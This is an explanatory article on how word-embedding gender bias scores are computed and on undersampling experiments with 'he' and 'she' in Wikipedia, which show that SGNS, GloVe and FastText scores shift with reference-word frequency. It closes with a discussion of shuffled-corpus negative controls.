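# Undersampling a training corpus to test where bias in word embeddings comes from

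## What is embedding bias, and where could it come from?

A word embedding assigns each word in a vocabulary a vector, a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, the corpus. Words with similar uses get similar vectors. For about a decade, researchers have used the distances between vectors to look for gender stereotypes. If the vector for "nurse" is closer to the vector for "she" than to the one for "he", they count the difference as gender bias, and often as bias in the corpus. Attributing the difference to bias in the corpus is justified only if the way the corpus portrays women and men is the only thing that can cause it.

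### From a corpus to vectors

Embeddings are based on the distributional hypothesis, which linguists formulated in the 1950s and which holds that words in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, apply it by counting the words that appear within a fixed window around each occurrence of a given word (four words on either side in their example). Each such appearance is one co-occurrence, and the counts for a given word form a vector. In their Wikipedia counts, "cherry" co-occurs with "pie" 442 times, with "sugar" 25 times and with "computer" twice. The same counts are 60, 19 and 0 for "strawberry", and 5, 4 and 1,670 for "digital".

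The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity. Multiply them entry by entry, add up the products (this sum is the dot product), and divide by the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Over the few columns that Jurafsky and Martin print, "cherry" and "strawberry" have a cosine of 0.97, while "cherry" and "digital" have one of 0.02. "Cherry" appears with "pie" seven times as often as "strawberry" does, but this hardly affects their cosine, which depends only on direction. Doubling every count in a row leaves its cosines unchanged. With raw counts, then, being more common doesn't change a word's similarity to other words, as long as it appears with the same words in the same proportions. If frequency does affect similarity, the effect must come from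 the more elaborate methods that people actually use.

Those methods compress the co-occurrence information into short vectors, typically of 300 numbers. The three that matter here are static, meaning that a word has the same vector in every sentence, whereas a language model computes a new one for each occurrence.

*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) introduced skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), which is part of the word2vec software. SGNS gives each word two vectors, one for when it is at the centre of a window and one for when it is a neighbour. For every pair of words that co-occurs in the corpus, training raises the dot product of one word's centre vector and the other's neighbour vector. It also lowers the dot product of that centre vector with the neighbour vectors of a few randomly drawn words,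 called negative samples. Words are drawn in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, so common words come up more often. Word2vec also skips many tokens of very common words during training. This is called subsampling, and it differs from undersampling, which deletes whole sentences before training begins.

*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) fits word vectors to a finished table of co-occurrence counts. It makes the dot product of two words' vectors, plus one constant for each word, as close as possible to the logarithm of their co-occurrence count, giving less weight to rare pairs. The method builds on the observation that ratios of co-occurrence probabilities reflect differences in meaning. In the paper's corpus, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely near "ice" as near "steam", while the ratio for "water", which is related to both, is 1.36. GloVe is still in use, and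 the Stanford NLP Group offers a set of vectors from 2024.

FastText extends skip-gram by using the spelling of words. In *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016) break each word into strings of three to six characters, including markers for the beginning and end of the word, and add up the strings' vectors to get the word's vector. This helps with rare words and heavily inflected languages. It also affects gender words, because "he", "she" and "the" all end in the same string ("he" plus the end marker), so the FastText vector for "he" always includes a vector it shares with other words.

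### Scoring a word for gender

The simplest bias score takes a target word x, a set A of female gender words and a set B of male ones:

bias(x) = mean cos(x, A) − mean cos(x, B)

A positive score means that x leans female. For a simple example, suppose vectors have two entries, with "nurse" at (3, 4), "she" at (4, 3) and "he" at (1, 0). Then cos(nurse, she) is 24/25, or 0.96, and cos(nurse, he) is 3/5, or 0.60, so the score for "nurse" is +0.36. If A also contained "woman", with a cosine of 0.80 to "nurse", the female mean would drop to 0.88 and the score to +0.28.

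Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) made this kind of measurement famous in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They argued that "nurse" will lie fairly close to both "woman" and "man" because nurses are human, so it is a difference between the two distances that suggests bias. They used "she" and "he" as their main pair because both words are frequent and have few other senses ("man" can also mean mankind). In an embedding of Google News, the occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper and protege. The positions of occupation words correlated moderately with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is (rank correlation 0.51). They concluded that embeddings "pinpoint sexism implicit in text".

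The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, compares two sets of target words instead of scoring one word at a time. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, modelled it on a psychological test of reaction times. With s(w) for the bias score of a word w, and X and Y for the two target sets, the effect size is

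d = [mean s(x) over X − mean s(y) over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

The effect size can be at most 2, and it was 1.81 for female and male first names against words for family and career. A related test on single words produced the field's most quoted number, a correlation of 0.90 between the scores of 50 occupation words and the share of women in those occupations in the United States. The paper interprets its results as reflecting biases in human culture, and the journal version by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, finds in text corpora "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases". This interpretation is still current, and the literature review in *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) presents the rejected null hypotheses of such tests as evidence of bias in static embeddings.

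Dividing by the standard deviation makes d hard to interpret. If every word in X scored 0.02 and every word in Y scored 0.01, all of them would lean very slightly female, but d would still be 2. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) similarly concludes from experiments that WEAT can confirm that a bias exists but does not show how large it is.

### Counting without an embedding

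There is an older way to measure association, and it will serve as a yardstick for the embeddings. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how much more often two words co-occur than they would by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, members of a mostly Buenos Aires-based group whose later papers are central to this subject, built a gender score from it by subtracting PMI(x, he) from PMI(x, she). The overall frequency of x appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves

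log [ P(x | she) / P(x | he) ]

Here P(x | she) is the share of window positions around "she" that x fills. Unlike a difference of cosines, the score has a plain meaning. With eight female and eight male words in place of the single pronouns, "nurse" scores 1.316 on a 2014 copy of Wikipedia. Without the logarithm, that is a ratio of 3.73, so "nurse" is 3.73 times as likely near the female words as near the male ones. The score also comes with a confidence interval, whose width depends mainly on the number of co-occurrences.

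PMI picks up only first-order association, which means two words appearing together. Second-order association means appearing with the same other words. In an example from George Mason University teaching slides, "wrote" is a first-order associate of "book" and a second-order associate of "said". Embeddings pick up both kinds, and more remote links as well. *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling* (Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde, 2019) demonstrates the more remote links with pairs of made-up words that had no neighbours in common, but whose neighbours had neighbours in common. In SGNS, the average cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between these words was 0.00, against 0.79 for words with no such link. In uncompressed vectors of PMI values, it was 1.0 for both groups, meaning no similarity.

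Whether this reach is an advantage depends on the purpose. Bolukbasi and colleagues thought it was, because "male nurse" is a much more common phrase than "female nurse". People leave the expected case unsaid, so naive counting could make nurses look male. The Wikipedia figure of 3.73 suggests that this risk is smaller when the count includes pronouns and uses a wide window. Valentini and colleagues objected in the 2021 paper that nobody can tell from an embedding score whether it came from words that appear together or from a longer chain.

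### Three places a score could come from

Suppose "war" has a score of −0.1. One possible explanation is that women and men appear in different contexts in the corpus. "War" may often appear near "he", or the two words may share neighbours such as "soldier" and "fought". Either way, the score reflects a pattern in what people wrote, even if the training method determines how much weight shared neighbours get. Most users of bias scores believe they are measuring such patterns.

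Bias could also come from how often each gender is mentioned. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2022) reports that "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times in the English Wikipedia of April 2021, a ratio of about 3.4 to 1. The paper rightly calls this disparity a type of bias in itself, but it is different from stereotyping. An encyclopedia could have three biographies of men for each biography of a woman, all written in the same terms, with the same professions and the same praise. A simple word count would expose this fault, but a measure of association should return zero, because no profession would be more typical of one gender than of the other. If the encyclopedia instead had equal numbers of men and women, but all the women were nurses and all the men surgeons, the pronoun counts would balance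 and detecting the stereotype would require a measure of association.

The PMI score does so in principle. Suppose a word appears 700 times near "she" and 1,180 times near "he" in the Wikipedia corpus. The raw count is higher for "he", but there are 2 co-occurrences per 10,000 mentions of "she" and only 1 per 10,000 mentions of "he". The ratio is therefore 2 and the score is log 2, or +0.69, which means the word leans female. If half the mentions of "he" are removed at random, about half of the 1,180 co-occurrences go with them. The estimate gets noisier, but its expected value stays almost the same.

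The remaining possible sources are the training method and the metric. An embedding might give a word a bias that the word's contexts in the corpus don't explain. There was reason to suspect this before anyone tested it on gender. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) lists earlier findings that the length of a vector varies with the frequency of its word, and that one can predict from a vector whether its word is common or rare. If the vectors for "he" and "she" partly reflect how often each word appears, a target word could end up closer to one of them for that reason alone. The 3.4 to 1 ratio of mentions in Wikipedia can affect a bias score only if the method is sensitive to word frequency.

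The origin of the bias matters when someone uses an embedding to study a corpus or the society that produced it, because the origin determines whether the finding is true. But bias can do harm regardless of its origin. For example, Bolukbasi and colleagues describe a hypothetical search engine that ranks John's web page above Mary's for a query about computer science students, because the embedding places male names closer to computing terms.

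### Why one corpus cannot settle it

In embeddings of the 2021 Wikipedia, common words lean male on average, with both SGNS and GloVe. Valentini and colleagues caution that the method may cause this, but that the most common words in Wikipedia may also really be associated with male words, either by appearing near them or by sharing neighbours with them. Correlations within a single fixed corpus can't separate these explanations, because each word has only one frequency and one set of contexts.

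Correlations with real-world statistics provide only limited evidence about embedding bias. The correlation of 0.90 with women's share of occupations is good evidence that contexts contribute something, and the 2021 Wikipedia study strengthens the case, since PMI did about as well on occupations (0.69) as SGNS and GloVe (0.71 each). But subtracting 0.1 from every score would leave a correlation unchanged, so it supports the ranking of the words but not where zero lies or whether a given word leans female. Differences in how often women are mentioned could also contribute to a correlation. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, 2026) correlated bias in embeddings of 2018 Twitter data from 99 countries and 51 US regions with statistical gaps in education, politics, economics and health. Countries where people tweet less about women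 may well have wider gaps. If the number of mentions affects the vectors, some of the correlation could come from that, even with no difference in how people describe women.

Agreement between methods has the same weakness. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that occupation words had similar gender scores in a word2vec embedding of news and a GloVe embedding of web pages, with a rank correlation of 0.81. They took this as a sign that the stereotypes were not an artefact of one corpus or method. The agreement makes a quirk of word2vec an unlikely explanation, but it cannot rule out a distortion common to both methods, such as one caused by male pronouns outnumbering female ones, as they do in most large corpora. WEAT's p-values do not solve this problem either. They give the probability that a random split of the target words would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If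 the words in X are more common than those in Y, a difference caused by frequency can also have a low p-value.

Researchers can separate the explanations by changing one suspected cause, holding the others as constant as possible, and retraining the embeddings. To test frequency, they can make "he" rarer by randomly deleting sentences that contain it, so that the remaining sentences are a fair sample of its old contexts. If the bias scores depend only on contexts, they should barely change. Valentini and colleagues ran this test with a single word on each side of the comparison, "she" and "he", so that they could trace any shift to the frequency of one word.

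An intervention on text usually changes more than the intended cause. Deleting a sentence to remove one "he", for example, also deletes every other word in it. Such a side effect is a confound if it could produce the same result as the intended cause. The intervention also needs a control, a comparison case that shows what happens when the supposed cause is absent, or present on its own. Here, the control could be a corpus that keeps the word frequencies but destroys the contexts.

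## How is one gendered word made rarer while the other is kept?

Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and Altszyler (2022) introduced the test in *The Dependence on Frequency of Word Embedding Similarity Measures*, with gender as the only example. In December 2023 they and Juan Sosa published an expanded version, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics*, which added experiments on ethnicity and wealth.

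### Cutting the corpus

The test starts from the English Wikipedia of April 2021, which anyone can download. Valentini and colleagues removed articles of fewer than 50 words, split the rest into sentences, converted everything to lower case and stripped out all symbols except letters and digits. This left 78 million sentences and 1.2 billion tokens. Their paper on gender bias metrics gives a total of 1.7 billion tokens for the same download. The discrepancy matters little here, because that paper's exact counts of "he" and "she", 11,815,189 and 3,517,570, agree with the rounded counts in the undersampling test.

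They then chose a target count for "he" and deleted randomly chosen sentences containing it until only that many occurrences remained. They did this for three target counts and kept the full corpus for comparison. They give the counts as powers of ten, from 10^7.07 down to 10^4 for "he" and from 10^6.55 down to 10^6.52 for "she". In plain numbers:

| Corpus | Occurrences of "he" | Share of "he" left | Occurrences of "she" | "She" per "he" |
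|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedia | 11.8 million | 100% | 3.5 million | 0.3 |
| First cut | 1 million | 8.5% | 3.4 million | 3.4 |
| Second cut | 100,000 | 0.85% | 3.3 million | 33 |
| Third cut | 10,000 | 0.085% | 3.3 million | 330 |

"She" loses 6 or 7% of its occurrences, depending on rounding, because some deleted sentences contain both pronouns. The third cut removes at most 15% of all sentences.

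Deleting whole sentences that contain "he" removes their co-occurrences without creating new ones, because context windows stop at the end of a sentence. Deleting only the pronoun would have moved the words on either side of it closer together, and some pairs that had been too far apart would have begun to co-occur.

Because the sentences are chosen at random, the rate at which a word appears near "he" should stay about the same, and so should its PMI score. But the counts used to calculate them shrink. A word that appears near one in every 1,000 mentions of "he" does so about 11,800 times in the full corpus but only about 10 times after the third cut, and a count that should be 10 will often come out as 7 or 13.

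Anyone repeating the test has to choose whether to cut each corpus from the previous one or from the full Wikipedia, since the published description is compatible with either. Both methods give the right counts, but starting from the full Wikipedia each time has the small advantage that an unlucky sample at one level doesn't carry over to the next.

### Training and scoring

Valentini and colleagues trained SGNS, GloVe and FastText from scratch on each of the four corpora, producing twelve embeddings, each with 300 dimensions and a window of 10 tokens. They removed words with fewer than 100 occurrences before applying the window, so in this case the words on either side of a removed word do become adjacent.

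Otherwise they used default settings. For SGNS and FastText they used a Python library, whose word2vec defaults, according to the source code of Gensim (2018), are five passes through the corpus, five negative samples for each word pair, and the usual exponent of 3/4 for drawing those samples. The window width varies at random between one token and the maximum, which gives more weight to close neighbours. The user has to select skip-gram, because by default the library trains a different word2vec model, which predicts a word from its neighbours.

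By default, word2vec also subsamples, skipping some occurrences of very common words, with a threshold of 0.001, or 0.1% of all tokens. "He" makes up about 1% of the full Wikipedia corpus but less than 0.1% after the first cut. SGNS therefore skips some occurrences of "he" in the full corpus and none in the smaller ones, so the first cut is less drastic for SGNS than the table suggests.

Training needs only a desktop computer. On the group's machine, each pass through the corpus took between half an hour and 1.2 hours with SGNS or FastText, so five passes take between 2.5 and 6 hours. According to Gensim's documentation, training gives identical vectors only if it runs on a single processor thread, which is much slower. Two embeddings of the same text will therefore normally differ a little, so a small shift in one word's score is not meaningful by itself.

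With a single gender word on each side, the bias score is a word's cosine with "she" minus its cosine with "he". Both cosines come from the same embedding, so vectors from different corpora don't need to be aligned.

Most studies use several gender words on each side. Valentini and colleagues themselves used eight in their paper on gender bias metrics, and these differ widely in frequency. The female words range from "hers", with 5,706 occurrences, to "her", with 3,720,408, and the male words from "boy", with 124,326, to "he". Because all eight words on a side count equally in the mean, a fall of 0.08 in the cosine between "war" and "he" would raise the score for "war" by only 0.01 if nothing else changed, compared with 0.08 if there were one word per side. The other seven words would also be affected, because sentences with "he" often contain "his" or "him". Using one word per side avoids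 both problems, but it does not isolate the vector for "he", since "she" and "war" also get new vectors in each embedding and either cosine may have changed.

The longer lists also help to judge how realistic the cuts are. The first cut roughly reverses the original ratio, from 3.4 "he"s per "she" to 3.4 "she"s per "he", which a real corpus might have if it were, say, a collection of women's biographies. Researchers have used pairs more lopsided than 330 to 1, although that ratio looks absurd for a pair of pronouns. *The Geometry of Culture* (2018), which measures gender, class and race in embeddings by averaging over word pairs, includes "his" and "hers" among its gender pairs, and "his" is about 1,700 times as common as "hers" in the 2021 Wikipedia. That pair is one of several, but it has the same weight as the others.

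### Which words get a score

The target words come from *The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018), a set of psychological ratings. In that study, 829 people from the University of Glasgow community, 72% of them women, rated words on nine scales. One scale measured how far they associated a word with male or female behaviour, from 1 (feminine) to 7 (masculine). Each of the 5,553 entries received about 33 ratings per scale.

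Valentini and colleagues used the norms mainly as a ready-made list of ordinary nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The ratings do not enter the bias score, but the researchers used them to pick individual words to follow from corpus to corpus. They reversed the scale so that high numbers meant female, then classed words rated 2 or below as male, 6 or above as female and everything else as neutral. They drew one word from each class in each of five frequency ranges. Since the average rating is close to the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.91, the cut-offs select only extreme cases, and a word rated 5.5, which most people would call feminine, counts as neutral.

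Of the 5,553 entries, 4,384 remained for the gender test. Part of the loss comes from homonyms. The norms contain 871 entries for separate senses, such as "ball (sphere)" and "ball (dance)", but a static embedding has only one vector for "ball". At least some of the 379 ambiguous words must have stayed in the test in their plain form, because dropping them all along with the separate senses would have left only 4,303 entries. The group also removed entries with capital letters and words missing from at least one embedding's vocabulary.

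The last filter removed every target word that crossed a boundary between frequency groups. The researchers had sorted the target words into these groups on a logarithmic scale and calculated each group's mean score in each corpus. Deleting sentences makes target words rarer too, so a word with 10,200 occurrences might drop to 9,700 and fall below a boundary at 10,000. If it then switched groups, the means of both groups would change even if no word's score did. The filter prevents this, but it also removes some words that appear especially often in sentences with "he".

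They compute a bootstrap confidence interval for each mean by redrawing the sample many times and measuring how much the mean varies. The intervals reflect differences between the words in a group, not how much the mean would change with another random deletion or another training run.

### The mirror experiment and two other biases

Valentini and colleagues also reversed the test. They deleted sentences containing "she" until 1 million, 100,000 and 10,000 occurrences remained (28%, 2.8% and 0.28% of the original number). "He" lost less than 2% of its occurrences. The target words and training methods were the same.

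The mirror experiment is useful because removing text might shift the scores regardless of which pronoun becomes rarer. If the balance between the pronouns is what matters, a shortage of "she" should push the scores in the opposite direction from a shortage of "he". Cutting "he" turns a male majority into a female one, while cutting "she" increases the existing male majority from 3.4:1 in the full corpus to about 12:1, 118:1 and 1,180:1. Neither experiment includes a corpus in which the two pronouns are equally common.

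In the 2023 version, Valentini and colleagues repeated the test with "african" and "european" as the reference words for ethnicity, and "rich" and "poor" for affluence. Both pairs are on the lists in *The Geometry of Culture*, which averages them with others. The target words again came from the Glasgow Norms, 4,641 for ethnicity and 4,617 for affluence. The norms have no scale for either, so they only supply the vocabulary here. "Rich" and "poor" also have senses unrelated to money, as in "rich in iron" or "poor visibility". These would complicate a study of class, but they hardly matter for this test because random sampling keeps the mixture of senses about the same.

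These versions also duplicate sentences, so that a reference word can become more common as well as rarer. Random duplication, like random deletion, leaves the proportions among a word's contexts about the same. When "he" drops to 10,000 occurrences, the training method has far less evidence about how people use the word, and that loss could explain any change in the scores. Duplication doesn't reduce the evidence, so a change that followed it would need a different explanation. The new pairs also extend the test beyond pronouns, which are among the most common words in English and might be a special case.

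### What would have counted against the hypothesis

The hypothesis was that bias scores can depend so heavily on how often the reference words occur that a different frequency could change, for example, which words in a corpus rank as the most gender-biased. This is easy to satisfy, because a large shift with one method and in one group of words would be enough, and Valentini and colleagues set no threshold for what counts as heavy.

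The clearest evidence against the hypothesis would have been if every group's mean score had stayed the same as in the full Wikipedia while "he" fell from 11.8 million occurrences to 10,000. If this had happened with all three methods, users of bias scores could have stopped worrying about the imbalance between pronouns, at least in corpora of this size. Scores that rose in one corpus and fell in the next would also have been evidence against the hypothesis, since chance alone could produce such shifts.

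A uniform shift would have been harder to classify, because it would change the sign of some scores but not the order of the words. The order changes only if frequency affects some words more than others. If common words rose by 0.10 and rare words fell by 0.10, a common word at −0.05 would move to +0.05 and a rare word at +0.08 would move to −0.02, reversing their order. The group looked at common and rare target words separately because opposite shifts like these could have left the average over all 4,384 words at zero.

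## What happened to the gender scores when "he" became rare?

Making "he" rarer moved common target words towards female with all three training methods. The methods disagreed about rarer target words, as Valentini and colleagues found when they compared the mean scores of their frequency groups:

| Method | Common target words | Rare target words |
|---|---|---|
| SGNS | More female | About the same |
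| FastText | More female | More female |
| GloVe | More female | More male |

They plotted the means and described the direction of each curve but did not quote individual scores, so the results show which way each group moved more clearly than how far.

### SGNS and FastText

With SGNS, the mean score of the most common target words rose as "he" was cut from 11.8 million occurrences to 10,000, while the means of the other groups stayed roughly constant. This counts in favour of SGNS, because the group means give no reason to attribute a fairly rare word's female lean to a shortage of "he". However, a constant mean can hide changes in individual words if some scores rise and others fall.

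The rise among common words is still enough to change a ranking. If common words gain 0.10 and rarer words gain nothing, every common word that was less than 0.10 behind a rarer word will overtake it. A list of the most female words in the corpus would then fill up with common words, even though the rarer words' scores had not changed.

FastText scores rose in every frequency group, and once "he" was rare enough, every group's mean was female. Valentini and colleagues write that this was true of "all words", but their curves show only group means, so a few individual words may have remained male.

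When every group leans female, we can no longer learn much about a particular word from the sign of its score. "War" would lean female, but so would nearly every other word. Valentini and colleagues warn that a word's bias can look high because the average across all words is high. Someone who scored only ten occupations couldn't detect this. Subtracting the average score of a large vocabulary would correct a shift that was equal for all words, but not one that varied from word to word.

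### How GloVe reversed the ranking

GloVe was the most sensitive of the three methods. Common target words ended up closer to the more common pronoun, and rare target words ended up closer to the rarer one. As "he" became rarer, target words with at least 100,000 occurrences moved towards "she", while those with fewer than 10,000 moved towards "he". For scale, "boy" occurs about 124,000 times in the 2021 Wikipedia, and "nurture" occurs about 3,000 times in the 2014 edition.

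The full Wikipedia also fits this pattern, since "she" is the rarer pronoun there and Valentini and colleagues reported in their paper on gender bias metrics that rare words lean female on average with GloVe. When undersampling makes "he" the rarer pronoun, rare words lean male instead.

Valentini and colleagues used GloVe to track individual words across the corpora because its distortion seemed the strongest. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle", which people rate as very masculine, scored as more female than "hostess". So did "new" and "art", which people rate as neutral. "Lioness" scored as male, and more strongly so than "wrestler", "battle" or "war".

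A researcher who trained GloVe on an archive where "he" was this rare, then listed its most female words, would find "war" and "battle" ranked above "hostess". The researcher might conclude that the archive's writers associated war with women, and could easily think of an explanation, since an archive with so few mentions of men must be unusual. In the experiment, any such explanation would be false, because the deletions were random and nobody had rewritten what the corpus said about women and war. The high rank of "new" should raise suspicion, because it is hard to imagine a text in which "new" is more feminine than "hostess". But a researcher who scored only words with some relevance to gender would never see it.

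"Lioness" is a useful check because a lioness is female by definition, so a male score cannot reflect a stereotype about lionesses. In the 2023 version of the paper, Valentini and colleagues again used GloVe to compare words gendered by definition with words gendered only by stereotype. The frequency of "he" affected both kinds in the same way.

The named words illustrate the effect but are weak evidence for it, since there was only one for each combination of frequency range and rated gender. The group means, which are based on 4,384 words, are stronger evidence.

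### The same lean in an unaltered Wikipedia

Valentini and colleagues say only that the reversals happen when the frequency of "he" is "low enough". Their most extreme corpus has 330 "she"s for each "he", which few real texts approach. At a ratio of three to one, a researcher might see the scores shift without seeing "war" overtake "hostess". Evidence from ordinary text is therefore also useful.

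The group's lead author provides some in his master's thesis. Valentini (2025), in *Estimación de sesgos en textos con Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, scored 20 very common words, most of which have little meaning of their own, such as "which", "after" and "have". He used the 2014 Wikipedia without deleting anything and had eight gender words on each side. All 20 words leaned male with SGNS, with FastText and with GloVe. With PMI, 11 leaned male and nine female, mostly by small amounts. "Have", for example, had a PMI score of +0.13, which makes it about 14% more likely to appear near the female words than near the male ones, but its embedding scores were −0.42, −0.35 and −0.45. (Some of the embedding scores are as low as −1.15, which is implausible for a plain difference of cosines. Valentini may have rescaled them, so only their signs are comparable with the undersampling results.)

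Valentini attributes the male lean to the male gender words being more frequent in Wikipedia. The thesis alone can't establish this, because PMI misses associations through shared neighbours, and some of these words may really share more neighbours with the male words. But all 60 scores were male, as one would expect if common words move towards the more common gender, and the undersampling test caused that movement through a deliberate, extreme imbalance. The imbalance in the thesis is natural, so although the cause of its male lean is uncertain, its agreement with the test on common words makes it more likely that the effect matters in practice.

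If it does, comparisons over time could also be misleading. For example, if newspapers mentioned women more often each decade but kept describing them the same way, GloVe scores would tend to drift towards female for common words and towards male for rare ones. A historian could mistake this drift for a change in attitudes.

### When "she" became rare instead

In the mirror experiment, which deleted sentences with "she", GloVe behaved as the first experiment suggested it would. Common target words moved closer to "he", the more common pronoun, and rare ones moved closer to "she". Valentini and colleagues also found the earlier SGNS effect among common words. Since the direction of the GloVe shifts depended on which pronoun was rare, the shifts can't be a general consequence of deleting text. But the mirror experiment does not separate the effect of the imbalance between the pronouns from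 the effect of having too little data about one of them, because each cut produces both.

The earlier pattern did not recur with FastText. Valentini and colleagues call this the main difference between the two experiments and write that they have "no hypothesis about the reason for this discrepancy".

The discrepancy weakens the FastText result more than it weakens the others. Something besides the balance between the pronouns must have contributed to at least one of the two outcomes. One plausible cause is FastText's use of spelling, because "he" and "she" share letters. Until someone tests this, the first experiment is good evidence that FastText scores depend on the frequency of "he", but not that they follow a simple rule about which pronoun is more common.

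### Ethnicity and affluence

In 2022, Valentini and colleagues concluded that changes in frequency can reverse the sign or the order of gender scores. They later added tests with "african" and "european" and with "rich" and "poor", and drew the same conclusion about the three kinds of bias taken together. This does not imply that every method distorts every kind equally.

The new reference words are ordinary adjectives, so the effect is not limited to pronouns, and studies of class and race have the same problem as studies of gender. For example, "poor" might be much more common than "rich" in a collection of charity reports. If GloVe followed the pattern it showed for gender, common words in that collection would lean towards "poor", and a researcher could easily take this as evidence of the writers' views.

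### What the error bars leave out

The bootstrap intervals around the group means appear to account only for variation between target words. But all 4,384 scores in a corpus use the same vector for "he". If chance in the deletion or training changed that vector's direction, it would affect all the scores, and the intervals would not reflect this.

The vector for "he" should also become less certain as the word becomes rarer. In *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024) developed a way to estimate the uncertainty of each GloVe vector from how badly the trained model reproduces the word's co-occurrence counts. In American texts from 1900 to 1999, uncertainty fell smoothly as frequency rose, so the positions of "she" and "large" were well determined, while those of "rigs" and "illumination" were much less so. By the same logic, the comparison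 between "lioness" and "wrestler" is less certain than one between two common words, especially when "he" occurs only 10,000 times.

One way to measure this kind of error is to train many embeddings on different samples of the corpus. Valentini considers this approach valid but too computationally demanding for a corpus as large as Wikipedia. It would be feasible today, because at the training times the group reported, one desktop computer could train 20 SGNS embeddings for each of the four corpora in about eight to 20 days. However, Vallebueno and colleagues point out that resampling documents can understate the uncertainty of a word that is rare but has similar uses across many documents, because each sample gives similar, sparse counts. An undersampled "he" is likely to be such a word, so this approach might still understate its error.

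Scores for single words have no error bars. Valentini explains in the thesis that the usual methods for one target word reshuffle or resample the gender words, which is impossible with only one gender word on each side. Using more gender words makes these methods possible, but still not very informative. With eight on each side, permutation tests on 4,661 target words found a significant gender bias in at most 0.32% of them for any of the embedding methods, at a threshold of 0.10. PMI with a test based on co-occurrence counts found one in 82.5%. The permutation tests measure how much a score depends on the choice of gender words, and with so few gender words, almost any score could result from that choice.

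Random error is still unlikely to explain the main pattern. It would have had to push common words in the same direction with all three methods, and then in the opposite direction with GloVe when "she" became the rare word. Repeated runs would be more useful for measuring the size of the shifts, particularly at the first cut, where the imbalance is one that real corpora might have.

### Work since 2023

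As of December 2026, nobody seems to have independently replicated the undersampling test or published a challenge to it. Valentini and colleagues presented the paper again at an Argentine symposium in 2025, without new results. The evidence therefore still comes from one group and one English corpus.

*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) is the closest recent work. It found that abstract words lean male and concrete words lean female in 12 models, ranging from static embeddings to recent generative systems. For single words the link was weak, with an average correlation of −0.085 between masculinity and concreteness. The correlation was almost unchanged, at −0.091, after controlling for the frequency of each target word, and the link also held among words of similar frequency. This is good evidence that gender scores contain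 more than the frequency of the target words. But the study did not make "he" or "she" rarer, so it can't show whether the link would be equally strong in a corpus with a different gender balance.

Other researchers have found that common words lie close to other common words in embeddings of English and 21 other languages. They interpret this clustering as a trace of how cultures develop, and their supporting material is published as *Data and code from: Statistical structure and the evolution of languages* (2026). The undersampling test is a reason to be careful with that interpretation, because common words in the GloVe embeddings moved towards whichever pronoun was more common, even though the only change to the corpus was the random deletion of sentences.

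## Does the effect survive when word order is destroyed?

Undersampling leaves real sentences in the corpus, so some overlooked feature of those sentences might have affected the scores. A more drastic test shuffles the corpus, keeping all the original tokens, including 11.8 million "he"s and 3.5 million "she"s, but putting them in random order. This removes everything Wikipedia's editors wrote about women and men and leaves only the word counts.

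A word that occurs 10,000 times in a shuffled Wikipedia of 1.7 billion tokens has 200,000 neighbours, counting ten on each side and ignoring sentence boundaries. By chance, about 1,390 of them will be "he" and 410 will be "she". But "he" is more common than "she" by the same factor in the corpus as a whole, so the word is equally likely to appear near any one mention of either pronoun, and its true PMI score is zero.

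Second-order association disappears too. Every word now draws its neighbours from the same pool, so all words have the same expected contexts, as if they were all synonyms. Their cosines should all be equal, though not necessarily zero, so every bias score should be zero.

If scores in a shuffled corpus still lean male on average, the cause must be chance or frequency, because "he" and "she" no longer differ in anything else (except, for FastText, their spelling). Repeating the shuffle tests whether the cause is chance, since a lean produced by one random arrangement is unlikely to recur.

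### Negative controls and the laws of meaning change

Epidemiologists and laboratory scientists call this kind of check a negative control. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) defines one version as a treatment whose outcome researchers assume to be zero. In the paper's example, an experiment on coffee and blood pressure, the control is sitting quietly and drinking nothing. If blood pressure rises anyway, something other than coffee is affecting the measurements.

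*Outta Control* (Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall, 2017) used negative controls to test three supposed laws about how words change their meaning. Earlier researchers had measured this change as the cosine distance between a word's vectors from successive decades. They had concluded that common words change less than rare ones, that words with many senses change more, and that typical members of a category (such as "robin" among birds) change less.

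Dubossarsky and his coauthors repeated the analyses on five-word strings from English fiction published between 1900 and 1999. For the control, they moved the strings at random between decades, so that each "decade" mixed text from the whole century and no word could have changed its meaning from one to the next. The correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change was −0.748 in the genuine corpus and −0.747 in the control. In a regression, frequency explained 67% of the variation in the genuine corpus and 56% in the control. The effects described by the other two laws also shrank and became small. Dubossarsky and his coauthors concluded that frequency probably plays a small role in meaning change. *Beyond frequency measures* (2026) describes the link between the two as still debated.

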